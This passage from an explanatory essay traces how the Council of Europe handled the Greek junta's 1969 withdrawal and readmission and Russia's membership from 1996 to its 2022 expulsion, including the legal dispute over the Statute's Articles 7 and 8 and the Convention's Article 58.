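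No foreign government could bring a case about anything the junta did after 13 June 1970, and this gap lasted until Greece rejoined the Convention in 1974. Some of the dictatorship's worst violence occurred in this period. In November 1973 soldiers and police crushed a student occupation of the Athens Polytechnic, and more than twenty people died. Days later Dimitrios Ioannidis, who commanded the military police, overthrew the junta's leader, Georgios Papadopoulos, and installed a harsher government.

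Three governments filed a second case within four months of the walkout. If Greece had been suspended and still bound by the Convention, they or others might well have filed a third over the Polytechnic. It is less certain what that case would have achieved, since Greece could have ignored the Commission as it did in the second case. Greece's withdrawal most likely prevented another authoritative record of abuses, and perhaps removed some restraint on officials who would have expected one.

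### Whether exclusion weakened the junta

The junta stayed in power for more than four and a half years after Greece withdrew. Much of the outside pressure on it had begun before then, so the effect of the withdrawal is hard to isolate.

The European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, had signed an association agreement with Greece in 1961 that was meant to lead to membership. After the coup, the EEC froze the agreement, limiting it to existing commitments such as tariff cuts and withholding new loans. *Grecia en el actual proceso de integración europea*, a Spanish journal article, records the Community's repeated position that lifting the freeze depended on a return to parliamentary democracy. The freeze hurt Greece economically. Leaving the Council of Europe did not reduce its trade or loans, but, like the freeze, it showed that the junta had no place in the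 political organisations of Western Europe.

Greece remained in NATO throughout its absence from the Council of Europe. The United States had held back heavy weapons after the coup, but it resumed full deliveries in September 1970, before Greece's withdrawal from the Council had taken effect. From 1972, American destroyers had a home port near Athens. A government of army officers could probably bear the Council's disapproval as long as it kept American support.

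The best evidence that outside pressure helped prisoners comes from the months before Greece withdrew. In November 1969, facing suspension, the junta signed an agreement giving the Red Cross access to political detainees. *Greek case*, an online encyclopaedia article on the proceedings, reports that torture and ill-treatment declined afterwards, and that international pressure kept the junta from retaliating against witnesses. The agreement was not renewed in 1971, when Greece was no longer a member. This sequence suggests that the threat of losing its seat influenced the junta more than actually losing it.

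The junta released prisoners after Greece left the Council. It soon pardoned and expelled Starakis, who had been sentenced to 18 years in the trial of the 34. In August 1973 Papadopoulos lifted martial law and declared a general amnesty. He may have wanted to improve Greece's standing abroad, but he was also trying to turn himself into a civilian president. The army restored martial law three months later, during the Polytechnic uprising.

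French diplomats had warned in 1969 that suspension would strengthen the hardliners. Ioannidis was a hardliner, but he took power four years after the exit, in reaction to Papadopoulos's reforms and the student revolt, so his coup only weakly supports the prediction.

The crisis in Cyprus brought down the dictatorship, and none of the events that led to its fall depended on Greece's standing with the Council of Europe. On 15 July 1974 the junta backed a coup against the island's president, Archbishop Makarios, hoping to unite Cyprus with Greece. Turkey invaded the island five days later. The Greek mobilisation was chaotic, the armed forces could not fight the war their leaders had provoked, and on 23 July the commanders called in civilian politicians. Konstantinos Karamanlis, a conservative former prime minister, returned from exile in Paris and took office the next morning.

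Scholars who doubt that diplomatic exclusion mattered much can point to this sequence. In The Third Wave (1991), the political scientist Samuel Huntington listed Greece among the dictatorships that military failure helped to end. But he also gave weight to the European Community, because people in Greece, Spain and Portugal saw democracy as the way into it. By that argument, exclusion could have had a slower influence, through what Greek politicians and voters wanted once the junta was gone.

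According to *Greek case*, James Becket, the lawyer who had helped to expose torture in 1968, thought that the junta had blundered by defending itself when it could have left quietly. If he was right, the inquiry and the publicity around it harmed the junta more than leaving the Council did. Being outside the Council probably added to the junta's isolation, but there is little sign that it shortened the junta's rule.

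### Readmission

The effect on the return to democracy is easier to trace, because the Council set a condition and the new government met it. According to *Admission de la Grèce au Conseil de l'Europe* (1974), a note by the Council's Secretariat, Greece had to apply like any new member. Its foreign minister did so on 31 August 1974, less than six weeks after Karamanlis took office.

In September, on France's initiative, the Committee of Ministers declared that Greece should resume its place as soon as possible and asked the Assembly for an urgent opinion. France had also done the most to keep the junta in the Council. On 27 September the Assembly heard the acting Greek foreign minister, Evangelos Averoff, and praised the reforms, but it withheld its formal opinion until Greece had elected a parliament.

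The Secretariat used the interval to prepare for Greece's return. It proposed giving Greece back its seven seats in the Assembly and suggested that the Greek foreign minister have his accession papers ready, so that he could take his seat at the same meeting where the ministers voted to invite him. The election was due on 17 November, the Assembly's Standing Committee would meet on the 27th, and the ministers would meet on the 28th.

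Greece had to rejoin the Convention separately. Because it had chosen to leave that treaty, it had to ratify it again and accept an amendment that had come into force in its absence. The Establishment Convention had lapsed automatically, so the Secretariat thought Greece would only need to confirm it.

Greece returned to the Council of Europe on schedule. The Parliamentary Assembly's *Réadmission de la Grèce au Conseil de l'Europe* (1974) noted that Greece had held free elections on 17 November. On 26 November the Council's ministers ended their follow-up of the first Greek case, citing "fundamental changes" in the country. Two days later they voted unanimously to readmit Greece, as Reuters (1974) reported from Paris. The new foreign minister, Dimitri Bitsios, took Greece's seat the same day, four months after the junta fell.

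## Russia as a member, 1996 to 2021

In 1974 the Assembly withheld its formal opinion on Greece's return until Greeks had elected a parliament, but it later recommended admitting Russia while acknowledging that the country did not yet meet the conditions. Russia joined on 28 February 1996 as the 39th member, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Joins Council of Europe* (1996). It stayed until the ministers expelled it in March 2022.

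### Admission before the conditions were met

Russia applied in May 1992, a few months after the Soviet Union broke up. Four legal experts concluded in 1994 that it did not qualify, as Giegerich notes in *Struggling for Europe's Soul* (2022). That December the Russian army went to war with separatists in Chechnya, a republic in the North Caucasus. In February 1995 the Assembly stopped work on the application and condemned the army's "indiscriminate and disproportionate use of force". It resumed work in September because it believed that Russia was seeking a political solution and investigating abuses. But the war continued until August 1996, six months after Russia joined.

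Article 4 of the Statute requires a candidate to be "able and willing" to meet the conditions of membership. The draft opinion put to the Parliamentary Assembly on 25 January 1996 declared that Russia was both, but members amended it. *Russia's request for membership of the Council of Europe* (1996), the text the Assembly adopted, states that Russia "is clearly willing and will be able in the near future". The new wording was more honest, but it meant that the Assembly was recommending a state that, by the Assembly's own account, did not yet meet the requirement in Article 4.

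The Assembly accepted promises of reform where Russia did not yet meet the Council's standards. Its opinion lists 25 commitments that Russia intended to honour. Russia was to ratify the Convention within a year, stop executions from the day it joined, withdraw its troops from Moldova within three years, and give up the idea that its neighbours formed a zone of special influence. The Assembly also relied on assurances that Russia would prosecute those responsible for abuses in Chechnya and improve the "practically inhuman conditions" in many pre-trial detention centres without delay.

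Daniel Tarschys, then Secretary General, summed up the policy as "better include than exclude". Brummer (2024), in *The Council of Europe, Russia, and the future of European cooperation*, explains that the organisation expected to have more influence over former communist states as members than as outsiders. Two weeks before the vote, David Atkinson, a British MP and one of the Assembly's three rapporteurs on Russia, conceded in the House of Commons that Russia had not reached the standards of membership, but thought it more likely to reach them inside than "out in the cold" (Hansard 1996).

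Supporters of admission weighed the risk in their speeches on 25 January (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, 1996). Lord Finsberg, another British member, said that admission would be worthwhile if it let a single Russian citizen in Astrakhan take a case to Strasbourg. The Hungarian member Szalay was not convinced that membership would improve Russian policy but was certain that refusal would be catastrophic, because an isolated Russia would be more oppressive at home and more dangerous abroad. Vladimir Zhirinovsky, the Russian ultranationalist, attended as a guest and unexpectedly supported this argument, telling the Assembly that rejection would be a gift to his party in the coming presidential election.

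Few of the doubters wanted to exclude Russia permanently. Gricius, from Lithuania, said that recent events in Chechnya raised strong doubts about Russia's readiness to observe the Convention. Briane, from France, said that Russia did not meet the conditions because it lacked the rule of law. He also asked whether the Council would have any means of checking that Russia kept its promises. He would have preferred to admit Russia on probation, but the Statute offers no such status, and he voted in favour. Thoresen, from Norway, conceded that a court looking only at the facts might have rejected Russia.

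Once Russia was a member, the Council could no longer withhold membership to obtain reforms. The French member de Lipkowski said that the Council could always suspend Russia if things went badly wrong, "as we did with the colonels' regime in Greece". But Greece had withdrawn before the ministers voted on suspending it, so the precedent did not show that governments would suspend a member, least of all one as powerful as Russia.

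The Assembly approved the opinion by 164 votes to 35, with 15 abstentions. Some governments took the opinion's list of commitments less seriously than the Assembly did. Baroness Chalker, a British Foreign Office minister, told the House of Lords in February that inviting Russia to join did not mean endorsing each point in the opinion. She later added that governments would prefer "a broad political assessment" of Russia's compliance to a detailed one (Hansard, 1996). Only the member governments could suspend or expel Russia if it broke its commitments.

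### What the Court did for people in Russia

Russia ratified the Convention on 5 May 1998, more than a year late. From 2010 onwards the Court received about 10,000 new complaints a year against Russia, and by the end of 2021 it had delivered more than 3,100 judgments in Russian cases, according to Brummer. Only Turkey, a party since the 1950s, had more. About 17,000 other applications against Russia were pending, nearly a quarter of the Court's total. Giegerich reports that 219 of the 232 judgments on Russia in 2021 found at least one violation, and that 83 of those concerned torture or inhuman or degrading treatment.

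The large number of cases strained the Court, and Russia made the strain worse by delaying a reform. Protocol No. 14, a 2004 treaty that simplified the Court's procedures, could not take effect until every member had ratified it, and Russia refused to do so until 2010. While they waited, the other governments drew up a stopgap treaty among themselves in 2009.

A judgment can require a state to do up to three things: pay the applicant, put right the particular wrong (for example by reopening a trial), and change the law or practice that caused it. Russia usually paid but was much less reliable about the other two. The European Stability Initiative (ESI), a think tank that campaigned for the expulsion, reports in its essay *Why Russia had to be expelled from the Council of Europe* that Russia had fully carried out 1,259 of 3,056 judgments, or 41%. *A Time of Reckoning* (Leach, 2022) cites a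 worse figure for the leading judgments of the previous ten years, 90% of which Russia had yet to implement.

The two figures measure different things. A leading judgment identifies a new problem and usually calls for reform, while the repetitive judgments that follow can often be closed once the applicant has received money and personal redress. A Russian who won in Strasbourg could therefore expect compensation, but had less reason to expect that others would be protected from the same violation. Two of the earliest cases show how far Russia would go to fix a problem that was widespread but not politically sensitive.

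Valery Kalashnikov headed a bank in Magadan, in the Russian Far East. The authorities arrested him in June 1995, and he spent more than four years in detention before a court convicted him of embezzlement. His cell had eight bunks for as many as 24 men, who slept in shifts with the light and the television on. The European Court of Human Rights calculated that each prisoner had between 0.9 and 1.9 square metres. Kalashnikov caught skin and fungal infections.

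The Russian government replied that his conditions were no worse than those of most detainees in Russia, effectively admitting that the problem was general. In July 2002 the Court found that he had suffered degrading treatment, even though nobody had intended to humiliate him, and awarded him €8,000 in damages and costs. Similar complaints continued, and in January 2012 the Court issued a pilot judgment in Ananyev and Others v. Russia. In a pilot judgment, the Court uses one case to deal with many like it and tells the state to remove the cause. In January 2020, Russia gave prisoners the right to seek compensation in Russian courts for bad conditions.

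That was 24 years after Russia promised to improve its detention centres without delay. Crowding had eased considerably by then, because the number of prisoners fell by more than half between 2000 and 2021. Much of that fall was probably due to changes in crime and sentencing, and only part of it to the Court.

The other case was brought by Anatoly Burdov, whose health was damaged by his work on the clean-up after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. Russian courts ordered the local welfare office to pay him compensation, but the office said it lacked the funds and did not pay him for years. In May 2002, in its first judgment against Russia, the Court held that a state cannot use lack of money as an excuse for ignoring its own courts, and awarded him €3,000.

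Burdov then won further judgments in Russian courts, and officials again paid late. Thousands of pensioners, soldiers and welfare claimants were in the same position. The Court made his second case a pilot judgment in January 2009 and told Russia to create a remedy. In 2010 Russia passed a law that let people claim compensation in Russian courts for such delays, and the Court required new complainants to try this first. The law covered only orders to pay money, so someone waiting for a flat that a court had awarded still had no remedy. The Court issued another pilot judgment, Gerasimov and Others v. Russia, in 2014, and Russia extended the law to such cases from 2017.

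These reforms were slow, but they helped far more people than just the applicants, and they did the government little political harm. In *Suspension and Expulsion of Members of the Council of Europe*, Dzehtsiarou and Coffey (2019) judged that membership had helped in individual cases like these, where the issue was low-profile and not politically sensitive. They found that judgments did not produce structural change unless the government wanted it.

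### The moratorium on executions

The death penalty fits that view less well, because abolition was politically sensitive and Russia still stopped executing people. Russia had promised to suspend executions from the day it joined and to ratify Protocol No. 6, which abolishes the death penalty in peacetime, within three years. Within weeks of Russia's accession, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the moratorium would not come soon, the Jamestown Foundation reported. Executions continued until August 1996. The Assembly protested in 1997, and Russia signed Protocol No. 6 that April.

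The Russian parliament never ratified Protocol No. 6 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which abolishes the death penalty in peacetime. In February 1999 the Russian Constitutional Court forbade death sentences until jury trials were available in every region, and Yeltsin commuted the remaining sentences that year. In November 2009, when juries were about to reach Chechnya, the last region without them, the court ruled that executions could not resume. It cited Russia's signature of the protocol and the commitments Russia made on joining the Council.

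Nobody can say how many death sentences Russian courts would have passed had Russia not been a member, but the link to membership is unusually direct because the judges relied on it. The protection was also fragile, since the death penalty remained in the criminal code and only a presidential policy and two court rulings prevented its return.

### Judgments Russia would not carry out

The judgments that most called for reform concerned the army and security forces in Chechnya, where a second war began in 1999. In February 2000 Russian aircraft bombed Katyr-Yurt, a village of about 20,000 people. According to Leach's summary of Isayeva v. Russia (2005), the Court found that the bombs could cause damage more than a kilometre away, that there was no sign that commanders had seriously planned an evacuation, and that soldiers stopped villagers from leaving for a time.

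Several hundred similar judgments followed. By December 2012 more than 120 of them concerned disappearances in the North Caucasus, and the Court held that the failure to investigate was systemic and ordered wide-ranging measures. Russia usually paid the families but almost never punished anyone. The Council's anti-torture committee normally keeps its findings confidential and goes public only when a state will not cooperate. Four of the ten public statements it had issued by early 2024 were about Chechnya.

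The other governments did little about this. Leach, who worked on these cases with the Russian human rights group Memorial, spent years asking diplomats to press Russia and met what he calls "complacent disinterest". He had a stake in the cases, but the record of inter-state complaints supports him. In the 1960s four governments with no direct interest took Greece to the Commission. In 2000 the Assembly complained that no government had brought a similar case over Chechnya, and none ever did. Brummer counts nine inter-state applications against Russia by Ukraine, four by Georgia and one by the Netherlands, which lost many citizens when a missile brought down flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. All three states were responding to harm to themselves or their own people.

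For years Russia ignored these judgments without claiming any right to do so. Then, in 2015, its Constitutional Court ruled that Russia could not implement a Strasbourg judgment that conflicted with the Russian constitution. Parliament then allowed the Ministry of Justice to ask the court to review any judgment the ministry thought might conflict with the constitution. If the court found a conflict, no Russian authority could carry out the judgment.

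Giegerich describes two cases in which Russia's Constitutional Court ruled against complying with judgments of the European Court. In Anchugov and Gladkov v. Russia (2013), the European Court had ruled against the blanket ban on voting by prisoners in Russia's constitution. The Constitutional Court declared in April 2016 that Russia could not comply, but the two sides later reached a compromise. Russia created a milder form of confinement whose inmates could vote, and the Committee of Ministers closed the case in 2019. The second case concerned Yukos, an oil company that the authorities had broken up through tax claims. The European Court had awarded its shareholders more than €1.8 billion, but the Constitutional Court blocked payment in January 2017, and the two sides reached no compromise. Russia also refused to pay €10 million that the European Court had awarded Georgia in 2019 for the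 mass expulsion of Georgians.

In 2020 Russia wrote the 2015 law's procedure for blocking judgments of the European Court of Human Rights into its constitution, which made the procedure almost impossible to reverse. The Venice Commission, the Council's advisory body of constitutional lawyers, had told Russia to repeal the law and objected to the amendment, insisting that "there is no choice to execute or not to execute" a judgment. The procedure blocked few judgments, and those on Chechnya went unenforced without it. It mattered mainly because Russia now openly claimed final authority over its obligations under the Convention while remaining a party to it.

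### Half measures, 2000 to 2018

The ministers could have suspended Russia under Article 8 at any point. In April 2000 the Assembly asked them to begin suspending it unless it made immediate progress in Chechnya. The ministers replied that there was "no need" to act, because the Council could help restore human rights there only if Russia remained a member. They took the same approach in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine and backed an armed separatist movement in the east of the country. Germany in particular argued for keeping Russia in. *Der Europarat, Russland und das Scheitern der Einbindungspolitik* (Brummer 2022) adds that governments feared a punished Russia would leave the Convention, removing protection that was at least partly effective.

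The Assembly could act only against Russia's parliamentary delegation. Each national delegation has to present its credentials to the Assembly for approval, and the Assembly used this power to impose penalties. Steininger (2021) describes this practice as a form of "irregular suspension". Its legality was doubtful, because Article 8 appears to leave suspension to the Committee of Ministers.

In April 2000 the Assembly took away the Russian delegates' right to vote. It restored that right in January 2001, although the war in Chechnya continued and Russia had made only limited progress, saying that the delegation deserved another chance to influence events there. The Assembly and the Russian parliament set up a joint working group on human rights in Chechnya. Russia's only penalty had been to miss some votes in a body that cannot bind governments.

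The Assembly's second round of sanctions against the Russian delegation lasted longer than the first and ended worse for the Assembly. In April 2014 it withdrew the delegation's votes, its places on the Assembly's leading bodies and its role in observing elections. It threatened to annul the delegation's credentials if Russia did not reverse the annexation of Crimea. Russia did not, but in January 2015 the Assembly accepted the credentials, with restrictions, for the sake of dialogue. A year later the Russian parliament stopped sending a delegation. This left the Assembly with no delegation to sanction, and its rapporteurs could no longer visit Russia. Because the Assembly also elects the Court's judges, Russian officials could argue that judges chosen in their absence lacked legitimacy.

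In mid-2017 Russia stopped paying its contribution of about €33 million a year and said it would resume only when the Assembly fully restored the Russian delegation's rights. By the end of 2018 it owed about €55 million. It also demanded new rules to prevent the Assembly from taking those rights away again, and threatened to leave the Council of Europe.

These penalties did not change Russian conduct in Chechnya or Ukraine. Suspension by the ministers might not have worked either, but Greece had made its one clear concession, admitting the Red Cross to its prisons, when it seriously risked losing its seat. Russia never faced that risk over Chechnya or Crimea, because its government knew that the ministers wanted Russia to stay.

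### The return of 2019

The budget dispute forced a decision because in mid-2019 Russia would be two years in arrears, the point at which the ministers were to consider suspending it. France and Germany brokered a compromise. In May the ministers declared that they would welcome all delegations at the Assembly's June session. The Assembly had rejected a change to its rules the previous October, but in June it voted by 118 to 62, with 10 abstentions, to let delegations present their credentials at once and to stop using the credentials procedure to remove members' rights to vote and speak. The Russian delegation returned without penalties, and Ukraine's members left in protest. Russia resumed its payments, settled most of its arrears later that year, and promised to fulfil its obligations in good faith.

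The case for accepting this deal rested mainly on the Court. In 2018 a group of leading Russian human rights defenders, quoted by Leach, had warned against driving Russia out because its exit would hurt ordinary Russians more than the government. They called the Court the last hope of justice for millions of people and said its judgments had improved Russian laws and court practice. Their view deserved particular weight because they had strong reason to want the Kremlin punished and knew from their own work what the Court could do. Thorbjørn Jagland, the Secretary General, also warned that a Europe without Russia would be a big step back.

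Opponents thought the Council was making concessions for access to the Court that was least useful where people needed it most. ESI argued that the right to apply to the Court was worth little if Russia could ignore the most important rulings, and accused Russia of blackmail for withholding payments. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia, and Andrius Kubilius, a former prime minister of Lithuania, warned governments in an open letter that history would harshly judge those who gave in.

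Dzehtsiarou and Coffey, both academic lawyers, made the more general case for tougher sanctions that same year. The Council of Europe makes membership conditional on shared values, whereas global organisations need every state to take part, and commentators often dismiss expulsion from them as fruitless. Dzehtsiarou and Coffey argued that a member that occupied parts of other members' territory, sponsored separatists and ignored judgments could erode the organisation's credibility. They wanted decision-makers to be readier to suspend or expel persistent offenders, and the Committee of Ministers and the Assembly to explain and justify such decisions openly, since a sanction's legitimacy depends on it.

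Each side had good evidence for part of its case. Detainees and people with unpaid court awards had gained from membership, while families in Chechnya and critics of the government had gained much less. But governments had other options besides keeping Russia on its own terms or losing it. They could have brought inter-state cases over abuses inside Russia. The Committee of Ministers could also have asked the Court to rule that Russia was failing to carry out a judgment, a procedure that Protocol No. 14 had introduced in 2010, but it never did so in a Russian case. Either step would have put pressure on Russia without ending anyone's right to apply to the Court. The change to the rules was the weakest part of the deal, because the Assembly gave up its main sanction to settle a dispute over money that Russia owed anyway.

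### After the return

Giegerich describes Russia's membership after 2019 as continuing "on probation", which is roughly what Briane had wanted in 1996. In early 2020 the ministers and the Assembly adopted a joint procedure for dealing with members that seriously broke their obligations. Either body or the Secretary General could start it, and it was meant to bring the state back into compliance through dialogue before anyone considered sanctions. Nobody used it against Russia, and attempts in the Assembly to penalise the Russian delegation failed in 2020 and 2021.

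The case of Alexei Navalny, the best-known opponent of President Vladimir Putin, tested Russia's promise of good faith. According to ESI, he had sent the Court 20 applications in the ten years to April 2021, more than any other Russian. The Court had ruled on 11 of them, each time in his favour. In 2018 it found that the authorities had arrested him at protests in order to suppress political pluralism. It had also found his 2014 fraud conviction arbitrary and unfair. Russia paid the compensation but let the conviction stand.

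In August 2020 Navalny nearly died after being poisoned with a military nerve agent, and went to Germany for treatment. Police detained him when he flew back to Moscow in January 2021. A judge then sent him to prison for breaking the terms of his suspended sentence from 2014, partly because he had not reported to the Russian police while in Germany. The Court had already condemned the conviction behind that sentence. On 16 February it ordered Russia to release him as an interim measure, an urgent order that binds a state while a case is pending. The Russian justice minister called the order "baseless and unlawful", and Navalny stayed in prison.

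The Court was sometimes slow to protect Russian critics of the government. From 2013, Russian organisations complained to it about a law that made groups with foreign funding register as "foreign agents". The authorities used the law to fine and close such groups. The complaints were still undecided in December 2021, when Russian courts ordered the dissolution of two Memorial organisations, including the Human Rights Centre. On 29 December the Court told Russia to suspend the dissolution until it had considered their case, but Russia disregarded the order.

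## The expulsion of Russia, February to September 2022

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The member governments, which had declined to suspend Russia over Chechnya and Crimea, suspended it the next day. Russia announced its withdrawal on 15 March, and the governments expelled it on 16 March. The Convention bound Russia for another six months, until 16 September. Lawyers still disagree about whether the ministers followed the Statute and whether the Court chose the right date for the Convention to stop binding Russia.

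### Suspension on 25 February

Poland and Ukraine proposed the suspension. According to OC Media, a news site covering the Caucasus, 42 of the 47 members reportedly voted for it, while Turkey abstained and Azerbaijan did not attend. Thirty-two votes would have been enough even if all 47 governments had taken part. The suspension was the ministers' first decision under Article 8.

The Committee of Ministers acted on the ground, stated in the Council of Europe's *Situation in Ukraine*, that Russia had seriously violated Article 3 of the Statute. It did not wait for a ruling by the Court. Its duty to consult the Assembly applies when it requests a member to withdraw, which it was not yet doing, so it only exchanged views with the Assembly in a joint committee.

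The ministers set out the effects on 2 March in the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)1 on legal and financial consequences of the suspension* (2022). Russia lost its seats in the Committee of Ministers, the Assembly and the Congress of Local and Regional Authorities, which represents local politicians. It still had to pay its contribution and obey the Convention. The Russian judge stayed at the Court, which continued to examine complaints against Russia. Russian diplomats could attend the ministers' meetings on judgments in Russian cases, but only to exchange information, not to vote.

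The governments at first suspended Russia rather than expelling it, partly to keep Russians under the protection of the European Convention on Human Rights. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) said in *Decision by the Council of Europe Committee of Ministers to suspend Russia's rights of representation* (2022) that Russian citizens had an interest in keeping the Convention. The Council of Europe said that the suspension was temporary and left channels of communication open.

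Kanstantsin Dzehtsiarou, who had argued in 2019 for tougher sanctions, doubted that the suspension would be temporary. In *The Closing Door in Strasbourg* (2022), a Völkerrechtsblog interview of 26 February, he said Russia could either end the violation, withdraw from the Council, or wait for the ministers to expel it. He thought withdrawal was the most likely. Petr Tolstoi, the deputy speaker of the Russian parliament's lower house, had already ruled out pulling back the troops. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, had called the suspension a "good opportunity" to restore the death penalty.

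### The Assembly's vote and Russia's letter

On 10 March Russia announced that it would no longer take part in the Council of Europe, but it did not give formal notice of withdrawal. The ministers decided the same day to consult the Assembly (PACE) on further use of Article 8. The Assembly met for an extraordinary session on 14 and 15 March.

Some members had changed their minds since 2019. One member said in the PACE (2022) debate that they had voted to recognise the Russian delegation's credentials so that people in Russia would keep their access to the Court, but called the war "a point of no return". Ingjerd Schou, the Norwegian rapporteur, wrote that even an immediate withdrawal of Russian troops would not repair the loss of trust.

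Russia's letter reached the Secretary General during the debate on 15 March. In it, the Russian government withdrew from the Council of Europe and said it intended to denounce the Convention. Tiny Kox, the Assembly's Dutch president, interrupted the speeches to report the news and told members that the letter did not affect their discussion.

The Assembly then adopted its opinion by 216 votes to none, with three abstentions (Ukrinform, *PACE votes for excluding Russia from Council of Europe*). The blogger Toshev (2022) identifies the abstainers as a Bulgarian socialist, a member of the German Left party and a Polish member who later said she had meant to vote in favour.

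In its opinion *Consequences of the Russian Federation's aggression against Ukraine* (2022), PACE concluded that Russia could no longer be a member. It advised the ministers to request that Russia withdraw "immediately", a word that members added during the debate, and to end its membership on the earliest possible date if it did not comply.

The ministers skipped the first step. Late that evening their chair, the Secretary General and Kox announced jointly that the organisation would proceed under Article 8. The ministers' representatives moved their next meeting up from 17 to 16 March. There they adopted the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)2 on the cessation of the membership of the Russian Federation* (2022), which ended Russia's membership that day. They noted Russia's letter in the preamble but based their decision on "the procedure launched under Article 8".

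### Why the ministers kept to Article 8

The ministers never published a legal reason for setting Russia's notice aside. According to Agence Europe's same-day news report, *Russian Federation officially excluded*, their representatives in Strasbourg considered the notice invalid because they had already started the Article 8 procedure on 25 February. However, Article 8 provides for asking a suspended state "to withdraw under Article 7", so a suspended state must still be able to withdraw.

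The timing is a better explanation. Because Russia gave notice in the first nine months of the financial year, its membership under Article 7 would have ended on 31 December 2022. The ministers ended it 290 days earlier. Otherwise Russia would have remained a member of an organisation founded to pursue peace while its army was attacking another member, although it would have stayed suspended, without its seat or vote.

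Both sides also cared about how Russia left. Russia presented its departure as its own choice, a response to the Council's hostility and "double standards". Jörg Polakiewicz, the Council's chief legal adviser, later compared membership to that of a tennis club, which lets members leave once they have served out their notice and settled the bill, but ends the membership of someone who sets fire to the clubhouse. Cowell (2025), in *Council of Europe Expulsion and the European Convention on Human Rights*, thinks the most plausible explanation is that the Assembly's members overwhelmingly wanted a symbolic expulsion.

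Because the Council used Article 8, Russia owed its 2022 contribution only up to 16 March, about a fifth of the year's total. If Russia had withdrawn under Article 7, it would have owed the full amount, as Greece did for 1970, though it might not have paid.

### Whether the expulsion followed the Statute

Three weeks later, Sebastián Mantilla Blanco argued in *A Backdoor Exit from the European Convention on Human Rights* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that Article 8 did not allow the ministers to set the date on which Russia's membership ended. They may do so only if a member "does not comply" with a request to withdraw. The ministers had made no such request, and Russia had already announced its withdrawal, so it had not failed to comply. In his view, Article 7 governed the exit, and Russia should have remained a suspended member until the end of December.

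Nikos Vogiatzis defended the ministers' decision on the ECHR Blog (2022). He acknowledged that they had gone further than the Assembly advised by expelling Russia without first asking it to withdraw. But he read Article 8 as a separate power to end the membership of a state that has seriously violated Article 3, whether or not that state cooperates. Article 7 covers voluntary withdrawal, and he did not consider Russia's exit voluntary because the other members were already removing it. He argued that a state should not be able to escape expulsion by sending a withdrawal letter first, and that nothing in the Statute prevented the ministers from going ahead.

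This defence has a sound purpose. If notice under Article 7 always stopped an expulsion, any government could wait until the last moment and then choose the slower, less humiliating exit. But Vogiatzis's reading makes the request to withdraw pointless, although Article 8 allows expulsion only if the state does not comply with it. The Assembly's wording had a similar problem, because it wanted Russia to withdraw immediately, but a state that withdraws under Article 7 cannot leave before the end of the year. On an ordinary reading, a state can lose its membership at once only if it refuses to withdraw.

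The Agence Europe news report treats the letter as making a request from the ministers unnecessary, since Russia had already done what they would have asked. That may explain why the ministers omitted the request, but the letter was not the refusal that Article 8 requires.

Cowell reports that two other lawyers, Drzemczewski and Lawson, considered and rejected several possible justifications: that Russia was trying to circumvent Article 8, that its notice had the wrong form, and that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Mantilla Blanco therefore has the stronger argument on the text, although no court has ruled on the point. The ministers could have reduced the problem by asking Russia to withdraw when they suspended it on 25 February. If Russia had not responded by 10 March, they would have had a better basis for expelling it.

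### The Court's resolution of 22 March

The unclear wording of Article 58 left the Court unsure whether it could still hear Russian cases after the expulsion. On 16 March the Court's president suspended the examination of every application against Russia. Agence Europe reported several days of intense consultations between the Court and the ministers.

All the judges then met in plenary session on 21 and 22 March. In a two-page resolution, the European Court of Human Rights (2022) declared that:

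1. Russia would cease to be a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022.
2. The Court could still deal with applications about acts or omissions that occurred until that date.
3. It would resume work on the suspended applications immediately.
4. It could still consider any legal questions about the expulsion that arose in individual cases.

The Court cited Article 58 without explaining how its paragraphs relate to each other. The only reason it gave was that the Convention's purpose calls for "practical and effective protection" of the people it covers. In effect, it applied the six months' notice for denunciation in the first paragraph to the third, which concerns states that stop being members. The Council's Secretariat had favoured the same reading in a memorandum.

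The ECHR Blog inferred that the Court had counted the six months from the expulsion and had given Russia's letter of 15 March 2022 no decisive role. The date does not prove this, because counting from the letter also gives 16 September if one follows the Greek case. Greece's denunciation of 12 December 1969 took effect on 13 June 1970, the day after six full months had passed. The judges mentioned both the letter and the expulsion in their preamble, so they could set a date without deciding which had ended Russia's obligations.

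The ministers adopted the Court's date on 23 March in the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)3 on legal and financial consequences of the cessation of membership* (2022). They also decided that Russia had to carry out the judgments covered by the Court's resolution, and that they would continue to supervise this. Russia could attend the relevant meetings but not vote. Like Greece, it remained a party to the treaties it had ratified that were open to non-members, and ceased to be a party to those reserved for members. It also had to leave the Venice Commission and seven other bodies for cooperation on subjects ranging from drugs to film production.

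### Whether the Convention should have ended at once

The Court chose the six-month period from among readings that lawyers had thought plausible. Before it decided, Vogiatzis was inclined to start from the view that the Convention had ended for Russia on 16 March, when its membership ended. He reasoned that if Article 8 allowed immediate expulsion independently of Article 7, the Convention should end at the same time.

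Mantilla Blanco also thought that Russia's obligations under the Convention ended with its membership, but he put the date much later. He read the third paragraph of Article 58 as a special rule that took its timetable from the Statute, so the first paragraph's notice period did not apply. In his view, the phrase "under the same conditions" preserved only a state's responsibility for past acts. Because he thought Article 7 of the Statute governed Russia's exit, he concluded that both should have lasted until 31 December.

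Unusually, the stricter reading of the Convention would have protected people in Russia for three and a half months longer than the Court's generous one. This is true only if Russia's letter was a withdrawal from the Council alone. If it was also a valid denunciation of the Convention, the ordinary six months would have expired in mid-September anyway. The wording leaves this unclear, since Russia announced its withdrawal from the Council but only an intention to denounce the Convention. Cowell doubts that the difference matters, because Russia had made its purpose clear.

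| Reading | End of membership | End of the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions of the ministers and the Court | 16 March 2022 | 16 September 2022 |
| Vogiatzis: immediate expulsion ends both | 16 March 2022 | 16 March 2022 |
| Mantilla Blanco: Article 7 sets both dates | 31 December 2022 | 31 December 2022 |
| Article 7, with the letter also counted as a denunciation | 31 December 2022 | Mid-September 2022 |

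Mantilla Blanco objected to the Court's reading mainly because of its effect on states that had joined recently. If the whole first paragraph of Article 58 applies to expelled states, so does its five-year minimum before denunciation. A state that ratified the Convention in January 2020 and lost its Council membership in March 2022 would then remain bound until at least January 2025. He thought this contradicted the Convention's link to Council membership.

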